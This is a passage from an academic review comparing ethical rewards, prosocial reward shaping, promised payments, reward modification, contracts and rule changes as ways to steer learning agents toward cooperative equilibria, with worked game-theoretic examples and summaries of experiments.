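The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation from the outcome with the highest total payoff. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, it is the smallest of their largest appeal factors. The appeal factor is the same ratio as $G/L$ in the bound on the ethical weight, with total payoff in place of the ethical return. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gains 2 while the total falls by 1, from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2.

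Like the ethical weight that the embedding process computes, the selfishness level depends only on deviations from the target, so it guarantees only that the best outcome is one of the equilibria. Willis and colleagues use a stricter standard and call a dilemma resolved only when cooperation is dominant for every player. In their scheme, the players agree in advance to keep a share $s$ of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest $s$ that resolves the dilemma.

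| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level (best outcome is an equilibrium) | 2 | 0 |
| Weight $a$ on the other's payoff (cooperation is dominant) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share $s$ of its own reward a player can keep (cooperation is dominant) | 3/5 | 2/3 |

The values are for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Stag Hunt. The selfishness level of Stag Hunt is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Like the computed ethical weight for the same game, this level does not reflect the risk that both players defect out of caution.

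The number of players affects these measures differently. Willis and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting earns 1 and cooperating gives the others a total of 3. With two players, each can keep up to 3/4 of its reward and still have reason to cooperate, but with three players, each can keep only 3/5. In both games a player cooperates once it values each other player's payoff at a third of its own, so it gives away more in the larger group only because there are more players to share with.

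Willis and colleagues also use a linear program to find more selective agreements, which can let players keep more of their own rewards. Suppose three players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next. If each player shares equally with both others, each can again keep 3/5 of its reward. If each shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep 3/4.

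Some games have no finite selfishness level, and Apt and Schäfer prove that the tragedy of the commons is one of them. In a small example, two villagers use a pasture, and one who uses a share $x_i$ earns $x_i(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Their total earnings are highest when their shares add up to one half, say 1/4 each. If one villager then takes an extra $t$, that villager gains $t/4 - t^2$, while the total falls by only $t^2$. The appeal factor, which is the gain divided by the fall in the total, is 4 at $t = 0.05$ and 24 at $t = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. However much the villagers care about the total, each still gains by taking slightly more than 1/4.

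Concern for the total brings the villagers close to the best level. With $\alpha = 10$ their combined use is 0.51, compared with 0.67 if they are selfish. An ethical reward can reach the best level exactly, for example by giving a penalty of 1 to any villager who takes more than a quarter. Before the penalty, the most a villager can gain by breaking this rule while the other obeys it is 1/64, so any weight above 1/64 on this penalty makes a quarter each an equilibrium. The penalty works because it stays the same however small the breach is. But the designer has to know that a quarter is the right limit, which the prosocial villagers don't need to be told.

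### Language-model agents that share a resource

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, apply this idea to agents built on language models that share a limited resource, such as a cap on how many requests they can send to an online service. Each agent weighs its own reward $R_i$ against the average reward of all $n$ agents:

$$U_i = (1-\lambda)\,R_i + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

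This is one of the four models of altruism that Apt and Schäfer compare, and they prove that a simple formula converts the level needed in one model into the level needed in another. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's game, agent $i$ requests an amount $x_i$, and when total demand $X$ exceeds the capacity $C$, all the agents share a loss:

$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X - C)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how harmful overload is. Once the system is overloaded, an agent gains nothing by requesting more if

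$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{n - \beta}{n - 1}$$

With five agents and $\beta = 1.6$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.85. An extra unit brings the agent 1 and reduces everyone's reward by 0.32, so the agent gains 0.68 while the other four lose a total of 1.28. The agent stops when it values each other agent's reward at about 0.53 of its own, since $0.68/1.28 \approx 0.53$. Like the shares in the previous section, $\lambda$ overstates the required concern. With 50 agents, the threshold for $\lambda$ rises to 0.99, but the required concern for each other agent rises only to 0.62.

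Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule with five small language models that had no training for the task. Each model controlled all five agents in a 20-step simulation. At each step, the model proposed several possible requests, and the agent made the one with the highest weighted score. Overload was frequent when $\lambda$ was small and fell sharply near 0.85. They tested only one model with $\beta = 3$, for which the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. Overload occurred at every value of $\lambda$ below 0.5 but not at 0.5 or above.

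These tests provide little evidence about language models, because formulas computed both scores. The models only proposed the options. Nor do the formulas quite match the theory. The agent's own score is its request divided by the largest one allowed, $x_{\max}$, and leaves out its share of the overload loss. The group score is the predicted total reward divided by a reference value such as the capacity. With these scores, an overloaded agent stops asking for more when

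$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{x_{\max}(\beta - 1)}$$

This condition doesn't include the number of agents. With a capacity of 20 and a maximum request of 10, the thresholds would be 0.77 and 0.5. The experiments varied $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1, too coarse to distinguish 0.77 from 0.85. The results confirm that agents need less concern for others when overload does more harm, but they don't test the exact formula.

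Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that the method depends on a good estimate of group welfare and that their analysis assumes identical agents. The threshold also does not determine each agent's share, because above it any division of the capacity is an equilibrium, including very unequal ones. A moral reward could specify fair shares, though someone would have to decide which shares are fair.

### Where the two kinds of reward part

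| | Ethical reward | Prosocial reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is added | A reward for acts the designer judges praiseworthy and a penalty for forbidden ones | Some function of the other agents' payoffs |
| Who controls it | The designer of the environment | Usually whoever builds or runs the agent |
| What the agent maximises | The moral reward first, then its own goal | A mixture of its own and others' payoffs |
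| What the theory guarantees | Ethical behaviour is dominant if it would be dominant for agents that cared only about ethics and then their own goal | Cooperation is dominant, given enough concern, if it always raises the total |

Ethical rewards and prosocial reward shaping can lead to different behaviour in the Ethical Gathering Game. Once both agents hold more than 10 apples, the ethical reward keeps them donating until the box is full, leaving up to 15 apples unused. If the ethical reward were replaced with $a$ times the other agent's individual reward, a prosocial agent would keep its apples at any value of $a$. The other agent already has enough to survive and earns nothing by taking an apple from the box, so donating wouldn't raise its reward.

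A prosocial agent may donate when the other agent is one apple short, even though its reward includes no explicit rule about need. Donating lowers its own reward by 1, and two steps later the other agent stops losing 1 per step. With the game's discount factor of 0.8, avoiding those losses is worth up to 3.2, so the agent donates if $a$ exceeds about 0.31.

But the prosocial reward responds poorly to need when help takes time. Suppose the other agent holds only four apples and would otherwise stay below 10 for a long time. Six donations in a row lower the giver's discounted return by about 3.7. They help the other agent only after the sixth apple, and discounting reduces that benefit to about 1.05. The giver would have to value the other's reward about 3.5 times as much as its own to make the donations worthwhile. The ethical reward of 0.7 arrives with each donation, so the same agent would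 start giving at once. In this game, the ethical reward encourages some donations that help nobody, but the simple fix described earlier solves that. The prosocial reward fails to encourage some donations that would save a life, and solving that would need a higher discount factor or a reward for progress towards survival.

Prosocial rewards also leave out everyone whose payoff is not part of the game. In the drowning-child example, the child is not an agent and so has no reward. Two passers-by who care deeply about each other's payoffs would both walk on, because diving in lowers one agent's reward and does not raise the other's. An ethical reward can cover the child, and it can also cover a promise or a norm against deception that no player's payoff reflects.

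Concern for others doesn't always rule out exploitation either. If the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 7 instead of 5, an agent that values both payoffs equally prefers to defect against a cooperator, because the two payoffs then total 7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. It prefers to cooperate only if it values the other's payoff more than 4/3 times as much as its own. An ethical reward of 1 for cooperating needs a weight above 4 to have the same effect, but that weight doesn't require the agent to care about its partner more than about itself.

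### Whether only ethical agents can learn independently

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that prosocial approaches change agents' utility functions so that the agents care about each other, whereas their own approach lets each agent learn ethical behaviour independently of the others. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, partly because "independently" could mean several things.

Prosocial agents can also learn independently, in the sense that each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe their method as "a simple modification to independent learning", and they apply it to one agent in a pair without controlling the other. However, a prosocial agent's reward depends on the other agents' payoffs, so the agent or its trainer has to observe them, whereas the ethical reward depends only on the state and the agent's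 own action.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues probably mean something stronger, that the agent has a dominant policy and doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Prosocial rewards can also make a policy dominant. Cooperation is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma once $a$ exceeds 2/3, and Willis and colleagues prove a general version for one-shot games in which cooperating always raises the total payoff. If $n$ players each keep $1/n$ of their own reward and share the rest equally among the others, everyone receives the average, and cooperating is best whatever the others do. Their condition closely resembles the premise of Theorem 1, with the total payoff in place of the ethical return. The theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is an advance because it covers games with many states, but their own gathering game doesn't meet its premise.

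An ethical environment has the advantage that it doesn't rely on other people's choices about how to build their agents. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, guilt worked only when enough agents had it, and a lone prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma is exploited. In an ethical environment, every agent receives the ethical reward. But this advantage comes from placing the reward in the environment. A designer who can add a moral reward to every agent's payoff could also add a share of the other agents' payoffs, if they can measure those payoffs.

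No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly. The gathering experiments compare ethical rewards with purely individual ones and with lexicographic learners, but not with prosocial agents. This is typical of the field, where Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams seldom share test settings and generally compare their methods with baselines that ignore ethics. They found only one kind of test that many researchers use, the fair sharing of resources among several agents, so a direct comparison should be feasible. One could train the same two gatherers, each on its own reward plus $a$ times the other's, and count survivors and unused apples.

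Cleanup would be a harder test for both. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, cleaning by two of the five guilty agents was enough to keep apples growing, so whether a third should clean depends on what the others are doing. Agents that care about the group's total reward therefore have no dominant policy and must learn to divide the work. A designer could try to make cleaning dominant by rewarding any agent that cleans while waste remains. But if that reward is weighted heavily, all five agents might leave the apple field to clean when two would be enough.

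## Payments, contracts and other ways to change equilibria

Ethical and prosocial rewards both add to each agent's earnings. A designer can also promise payments, rewrite the original rewards, let the agents sign contracts, or change the rules. Most of these methods are forms of equilibrium design. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) explains that an equilibrium designer can change only the incentives of an existing game, whereas a mechanism designer can create the game from scratch. The methods differ in how much they cost once everyone behaves as intended, and in how firmly they secure that behaviour.

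### Promises that may never come due

Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2011) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising the players payments that depend on what all of them do. The outsider cannot fine the players, forbid an action or change the rules. The players believe the promises, and the outsider sees every action. The players are assumed only to avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The promises are a k-implementation of an outcome if such players must produce that outcome and the outsider then pays at most $k$ in total.

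For a single outcome $z$ in a finite game, the lowest possible price is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \Big(\max_{a}\, U^i(a, z^{-i}) \;-\; U^i(z)\Big)$$

where $U^i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a$ ranges over that player's actions and $z^{-i}$ is what the others do in $z$. This is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. To make the target action dominant, the outsider has to promise each player enough to outweigh temptation in every situation the others might create. But only one of those promises comes due, the one for the situation in which everybody complies. If $z$ is already a Nash equilibrium, that promise is zero.

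A promised payment solves the problem of the two drivers, which no ethical weight could solve. Suppose each driver earns 1 from passing safely and 0 otherwise, and an outsider promises 2 to any driver who keeps right while the other keeps left. Keeping right then earns 1 instead of 0 if the other driver keeps right, and 2 instead of 1 if the other keeps left. Keeping right is therefore dominant, so both drivers do it and the outsider pays nothing.

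In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to pay some of what it promises. It must offer each player 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. Both players then cooperate and collect 2 each, so the total payment is $k = 4$. In Stag Hunt, a promise of 1 for cooperating with a defector is enough, and the outsider never has to pay it.

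An outsider who promises payments to make the desired actions dominant can still lose money if the players collude. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two users choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user earns 6 alone on the fast server and 4 alone on the slow one, and half as much if they share. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast server and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast server is then dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they earn 10 between them and the outsider pays nothing. But if they could make a side deal, both could pick the fast server and split 16, including the outsider's 10.

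### Whether the smallest weight is the cheapest design

An ethical weight rewards every praiseworthy act, including those that agents would have done anyway. The table compares the two methods on games from earlier sections. In the first two games, cooperating earns an ethical reward of 1.

| Game and target | Smallest weight for dominance | Paid at that weight when all comply | Price of k-implementation |
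|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt, both cooperate | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One rescuer is enough, both dive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two rescuers are needed, both dive | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The last row shows why the weight can be so expensive. It has to be 4 because diving alone earns so little ethical return, but the same weight also multiplies the much larger return that each agent earns when both dive. A weight of 1 would cut the cost to 2, but diving would then be only a Nash equilibrium. With promises, the designer can set a separate payment for each situation, and so can make diving dominant for what it would cost to make it only a Nash equilibrium.

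The smallest weight therefore minimizes the total added reward only among multiples of one fixed ethical reward. The weight doesn't measure that total, because rescaling the ethical rewards changes the weight but not the total. In the gathering game with a five-apple box, each rewarded donation adds $0.7 \times 2.6 = 1.82$ to the giver's reward, although a giver with no apple in reach loses only 1 by donating.

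Penalties can make cooperation dominant without the designer paying anything. In the prisoner's dilemma with a weight of 2, cooperation is dominant whether defecting earns −1 or cooperating earns 1, but the designer pays nothing in the first case. Monderer and Tennenholtz exclude fines because their outsider has no power to collect them, but the designer of an environment usually does. The drawback of replacing all praise with penalties is that every good deed becomes a duty.

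The price also depends on which outcome the outsider targets. If one rescuer is enough, the outsider can save the child at half the price by promising 1 to a single agent. But this breaks the equal-treatment condition, and the child drowns if the chosen agent fails. Finding such savings is hard in general. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a set of acceptable outcomes can be implemented for a given price, so no known algorithm does this quickly for every game.

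These sums matter only when the designer has to hand something over, such as money or computing time, and not in a simulator, where a reward is just a number.

### Paying agents that learn

Players who learn by trial and error will not spot a dominant strategy at once, so even a target with a price of zero takes some money to reach. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that, over many rounds, each player does about as well on average as its best fixed strategy would have done. It proves that no fixed total budget is enough for every number of rounds, but that a budget growing more slowly than the number of rounds is enough for any deterministic Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. The average payment per round then shrinks towards zero. For targets that are not equilibria, *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided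 Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average payment that shrinks towards zero is not always enough, and derives a lower bound on the constant payment needed in every round. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such target, and it takes 4 per round.

Games with several moves are harder to steer, because the designer may see only the moves players make, not what they would have done at points the game did not reach. Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer with this limited view cannot, in general, steer players if the payment per round has a constant cap, even toward the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Steering becomes possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds. An ethical reward avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the current state and the agent's own action.

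### The smallest change to a game's rewards

A designer who can change any entry of the reward function might look for the smallest change that produces a chosen behaviour. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) study this problem for an attacker who tampers with recorded rewards before several agents learn from them. They show that the attacker can make the target policies a dominant equilibrium, and they give linear programs that solve the problem efficiently. The problem is close to ethical embedding, except that the designer is hostile.

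Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, require instead that the target be the game's only Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning that it is an equilibrium from every state and at every step. Their theory covers two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between $-b$ and $b$. A suitable modification exists exactly when two conditions hold:

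- In every state and at every step, the two target policies randomise over the same number of actions.
- The range the designer allows for the first player's expected total includes a number strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$.

The first condition is necessary for the equilibrium to be unique. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent between the actions it mixes. If one player mixes three actions and the other two, these equations don't determine the three probabilities uniquely, so there are other equilibria. Deterministic policies always meet the condition, since each player uses one action.

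Wu and colleagues find the change by minimising its cost subject to linear constraints. These require each player to be indifferent between its target actions and to lose at least a small margin by choosing any other. The method then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, which makes the equilibrium unique with probability 1.

In one test, Wu and colleagues changed a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors. In the original equilibrium, players choose three of the actions a ninth of the time each and the other two a third of the time each. Changing one payoff from 1 to 3 and another from −1 to −3 makes all five equally likely, for a total change of 4, which they call the one-time cost. Their "forever" cost counts a change only when play reaches it. Each altered payoff comes up on average once in 25 rounds, so the forever cost is $2 \times 2/25 = 0.16$ per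 round.

When the target is deterministic, the designer can often sustain it forever at no cost by leaving the payoffs at the target alone and making every deviation worse. Unlike k-implementation, this can be free even if the target was not originally an equilibrium, because the designer can take rewards away.

The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the size of the one-time change to its payoffs is easy to work out. Raising each player's payoff for cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector makes a total change of 6 across both players. An ethical weight of 2 raises both of these payoffs by 2, for a total of 8, so the smallest weight doesn't give the smallest change either. But the weight applies the same rule in every situation, which makes it easier to state and defend than a list of altered payoffs.

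### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also change their own incentives. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a formal contract as a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always sum to zero, and there can be a one-off transfer on signing. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes their rewards.

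In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player slightly more than 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns less than 3, and cooperating with a defector earns more than 2, so cooperation is dominant. Neither player pays anything when both cooperate, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider would have to pay 4 for the same result. The contract is cheaper because the players consent to fines, which they have reason to do since each would get only 1 without it.

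Christoffersen and colleagues state a general theorem that if all agents see the full state, a single agent proposes, and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total return. The proposer designs a contract that punishes any departure from the best joint policy and sets the signing transfer so that the others are just willing to accept, which lets it keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total rises from 2 to 6, of which the proposer gets 5 and the other player still gets 1.

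The claim that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal is too strong, because a contract takes effect only if all agents accept it. If each player expects the other to refuse, neither gains by accepting, so refusing all contracts and then defecting is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof assumes that agents accept any contract that leaves them better off, which would be reasonable if they were asked one after another. Christoffersen and colleagues also show that the result can fail when more than one agent may propose contracts.

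A contract that maximises the total payoff can still lead to unethical behaviour. If the temptation payoff is 7, the total is highest when one player defects, so the contract would have that player defect and compensate the victim. Contracts also serve only the people who sign them, so they would not help a child drowning in a pond.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on games including Harvest and Cleanup. They wrote the form of each contract by hand and let the agents set one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste an agent removes in Cleanup. A training method designed for contracts produced higher total reward than selfish training in every case except two-agent Harvest, where the agents rarely get in each other's way. Ethical embedding has not been tested on Cleanup in a comparable way.

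*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, in four one-shot dilemmas. The agents played against each other, with instructions to maximise their own points. Before a game with contracts, each agent proposed a contract and all of them voted to choose one. The results are on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

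| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Contracts did best, but the gains varied by model. Agents built on GPT-4o averaged 0.45, while those built on Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, above the payoff for full cooperation. Each pairing was run only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match. Tewolde and colleagues note that rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium in their setting too.

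Contracts can also work better as code than in plain language. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had two copies of a language model cross a board on which each needed the other's coloured chips. When neither could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that ran as code, and 46% with a plain-language contract that another model interpreted. The agents with plain-language contracts seem to have trusted them too much. Their contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but they proposed fewer than half as many further deals. On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's.

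### Programs that learn which incentives to give

A designer who doesn't know the right payments can train a program to find them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a planning agent that sets rewards and penalties by predicting how the players' next learning step will change their behaviour. In some simple dilemmas, cooperation was unstable unless the planner kept intervening. A likely reason, based on the price formula, is that cooperation that is not an equilibrium requires a payment every time.

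*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combined learning with k-implementation. It used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other, so an agent that takes the other's coin gains 0.2 and deprives its rival of 1. A third program, the principal, recommends an action to each agent and then pays them according to what both did. It learns to maximise the agents' total reward and, as a secondary goal, to keep payments low. It also aims for payments that make following its advice each agent's best choice, whatever the other does.

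Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch against the finished principal. The agents followed the principal's advice in 80% to 90% of states, and their total reward was close to that of fully cooperative agents. Payments made up just over 30% of that reward. When the researchers spent the same share on a flat subsidy, giving each agent a fixed proportion of the total reward, the total was much lower because the subsidy was too large in some states and too small in others.

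An ethical designer could instead penalise taking the other agent's coin. Based on immediate rewards alone, a penalty of 1 with a weight slightly above 0.2 would be enough to deter this, and no penalties would be applied once the agents complied. But the designer would have to know in advance that taking the coin is the problem, whereas the principal learned this from the total reward.

### Changing the rules

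Rules can also change what actions do. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) models norms as changes to a world's transitions, and counts a norm as aligned with a value if the new transitions lead to states that rank higher under that value. In the gathering game, the donation box could stay shut for an agent that already holds 10 apples. This norm would need no weight in the reward, and it would bind even an agent whose owner trains it on a different reward, which no reward in the environment can do. Rules are less suited to praiseworthy acts, since moving surplus apples to the box automatically would be a tax rather than a donation.

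Several researchers have tried to generate norms by computer. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) lets simulated agents interact, detects situations in which they need to coordinate, and searches for norms that no agent gains by abandoning once everyone has adopted them. Simulated cars that cared enough about avoiding collisions always arrived at norms that prevented them. Such norms need no sanctions because they are already equilibria, which is also why some outcomes have a k-implementation price of zero. For agents whose goals conflict with the system's, the researchers plan to add sanctions, which again raises the question of how large the sanctions should be.

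A designer can also infer a norm from records of past behaviour, each labelled acceptable or not. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-complete, so it is likely to become intractable for large systems.

### Who chooses, who pays and what the designer must know

| Method | Cost when everyone complies | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
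| Ethical weight | The weight times all praise earned | Ethical behaviour is dominant | It would already be dominant for agents that put ethics first |
| k-implementation | What each agent could gain by deviating alone | Target is dominant | Visible actions, credible promises |
| Minimal reward change | Can be zero for deterministic targets | Target is the only equilibrium | Two players, zero-sum, fixed length |
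| Formal contract | Nothing from outside | Highest total return, if agents accept whatever benefits them | One proposer, full information |
| Learned payments | Just above 30% of total reward in the Coin Game | Observed in experiments, not proved for trained networks | Access to the agents' learning during training |
| Rule change | No payments | Forbidden acts become impossible | Control over how the environment works |

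None of these methods determines what the target should be. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider may serve the community or itself, and Wu and colleagues' mathematics works equally well for a regulator and an attacker. Contracts and learned payments aim at the highest total reward, and choosing that aim is itself a moral choice. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) infers rewards from examples of group behaviour, but somebody has to choose the measure of resilience that ranks them.

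Changing agents' incentives also raises the question of who ought to pay. An outsider funds k-implementation and the principal's payments, whereas the signatories fund a contract, and the weakest of them may get little from it. A penalty shifts the burden to the agents, who might then prefer not to take part. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) avoids outside funding by using incentives that sum to zero. In games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, these incentives make the social optimum the only equilibrium of its type.

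Most of these methods also require the designer to know what the agents want. The ethical weight, for example, depends on each agent's individual gain from behaving unethically, which a third party may not disclose. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a designer can learn agents' preferences by experiment. The designer adjusts payments to minimize the agent's total reward while the agent learns to maximize it. In the long run, the average payments cancel the agent's preferences between actions, and so reveal them. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of joint actions, so the method is practical for a small one-shot game but far too slow for the gathering game if every policy counts as an action.

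A designer who offers agents payments and watches how they respond learns only the differences in payoff between each agent's own options. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might give each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A second game could subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates. Defecting still gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the players behave as before. But mutual cooperation now gives each of them 0, which is less than the 1 they get from mutual defection. The designer cannot tell the two games apart by watching behaviour, with or without payments. The differences are enough to calculate an ethical weight of 2 for cooperation, but not to find out whether mutual cooperation is better for the players than mutual defection.

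## Whether learning agents reach and keep the ethical equilibrium

An ethical weight changes what agents do only if they find the best response and keep playing it. Mayoral-Macau writes that third parties who train agents in the environment will "consistently obtain aligned policies", because any learning algorithm that optimises the merged reward will produce them. This requires that an ethical equilibrium exists and that the learners find it and keep playing it. The theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues establishes only that one exists, and only in games that meet its premise.

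### Why a dominant policy helps independent learners

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. If their behaviour never changes, it faces a single-agent problem, and Q-learning provably finds the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its learning rate towards zero at a suitable pace. If the others are learning too, the problem changes while the agent is solving it, so the proof no longer applies.

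A dominant policy helps because the solution stays the same while the problem changes. Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating, at weight $w$. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains

$$(3+w)\,q + w\,(1-q) - \big[5q + (1-q)\big] = w - 1 - q$$

When $w$ is above 2, this is positive for every $q$. An agent that keeps adjusting its probability of cooperating in the direction that raises its expected reward will therefore end up always cooperating, whatever its partner does.

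In games with many states, the same conclusion holds if agents learn in turn. Each agent finds its dominant policy while the others stay fixed, so after one round every agent is at the dominant equilibrium. But outsiders who bring their own agents will usually train them at the same time. A partner that is still learning acts on what happened earlier, whereas the definition of dominance covers only partners whose behaviour depends on the current state alone. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that an agent with a dominant policy can learn it without considering the others, but they do not prove that simultaneous Q-learners converge. In their experiments the learning rate fell from 0.9 to 0.05 rather than to zero, so the standard convergence proof would not strictly apply even to a single agent.

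Learning can also be slow when the weight is barely sufficient. Suppose two Q-learners play the dilemma at a weight of 2.01, and the first cooperates while the second defects. The second receives 5 per round and would receive 5.01 by cooperating. But it last tried cooperating when the first was still defecting, so it estimates the value of cooperating at 2.01. If it tries cooperating once in 20 rounds, and each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new reward, the estimate takes 55 tries, or about 1,100 rounds, to exceed 5. At a weight of 3 it takes 11 tries, or about 220 rounds. Until then, the first agent's individual payoff is 0 in almost every round.

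Random events make this worse. If the first agent happens to try defecting just as the second tries cooperating, the second agent's estimate can drop by 0.3, which is 30 times the margin it is trying to detect. A minimal weight therefore hides the difference between ethical and unethical behaviour, whereas an excessive weight, as an earlier section explained, hides differences in individual return.

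### Unethical equilibria that attract learners

As an earlier section showed, a small ethical weight leaves two equilibria in Stag Hunt, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains

$$w - 1 + 2q$$

Suppose both agents start with some probability of cooperating and gradually adjust it towards whatever earns more. At a weight of 0.5, they reach mutual cooperation if their two starting probabilities add up to more than 0.5, and mutual defection if they add up to less. If each starting probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of pairs that end in mutual defection is $(1-w)^2/2$ for weights up to 1:

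| Ethical weight | Pairs that learn to defect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 or more | None |

Every weight in the table meets the definition of an ethical environment that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use.

Random starting points make the low weights seem more effective than they are. Two agents that previously trained on selfish rewards might each cooperate only 1% of the time. Even at a weight of 0.9, they would return to defecting, because cooperating earns more reward only if the partner cooperates more than 5% of the time. The five-agent gathering experiments did not test this, because all their agents started untrained. To find out whether an unethical equilibrium attracts learners, a designer would also have to start some agents from selfish policies.

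### Ethical on average

The guarantee applies to expected returns, which average over many possible episodes. It also applies to single episodes when the highest possible normative return is zero. Normative rewards are never positive, so only a policy that practically never breaks a norm can average zero.

Judging policies by their average normative return matters when some violations are unavoidable. Suppose an agent must choose between a route with one certain violation and a route with a 5% chance of ten violations. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the expected normative returns are −1 and −0.5, so the ethical policy takes the second route, and on average one episode in 20 contains ten violations. A designer who considers that worse than one certain violation cannot express this preference with a fixed penalty per violation.

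How violations are spread across episodes also matters when training only comes close to the best policy. An average of 0.1 violations per episode could mean one violation in every tenth episode or ten in every hundredth. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured this difference in Craftax, a survival game in which a single agent gathers resources and fights creatures. In one version, killing a harmless animal counted as a violation, and an agent trained without any penalty killed harmless animals in 95% of episodes.

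The researchers compared several ways of training agents to avoid this. One was a weighted sum with a fixed ethical weight, as in ethical embedding. Another, the Lagrangian method, raised the penalty whenever average violations exceeded a set limit. A third scored each episode as a whole. With a budget of one violation, its score was

$$u = g(v)\,R - v$$

where $R$ is the game reward collected in the episode, $v$ is the number of violations, and $g(v)$ is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. A second violation therefore wipes out nearly all credit for that episode, and good behaviour in other episodes cannot make up for it.

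When Singh and colleagues plotted average game reward against average violations, the methods were indistinguishable. They then compared agents with similar average rewards, over about 2,400 episodes each:

| | Whole-episode score | Lagrangian | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game reward | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with more than one violation | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

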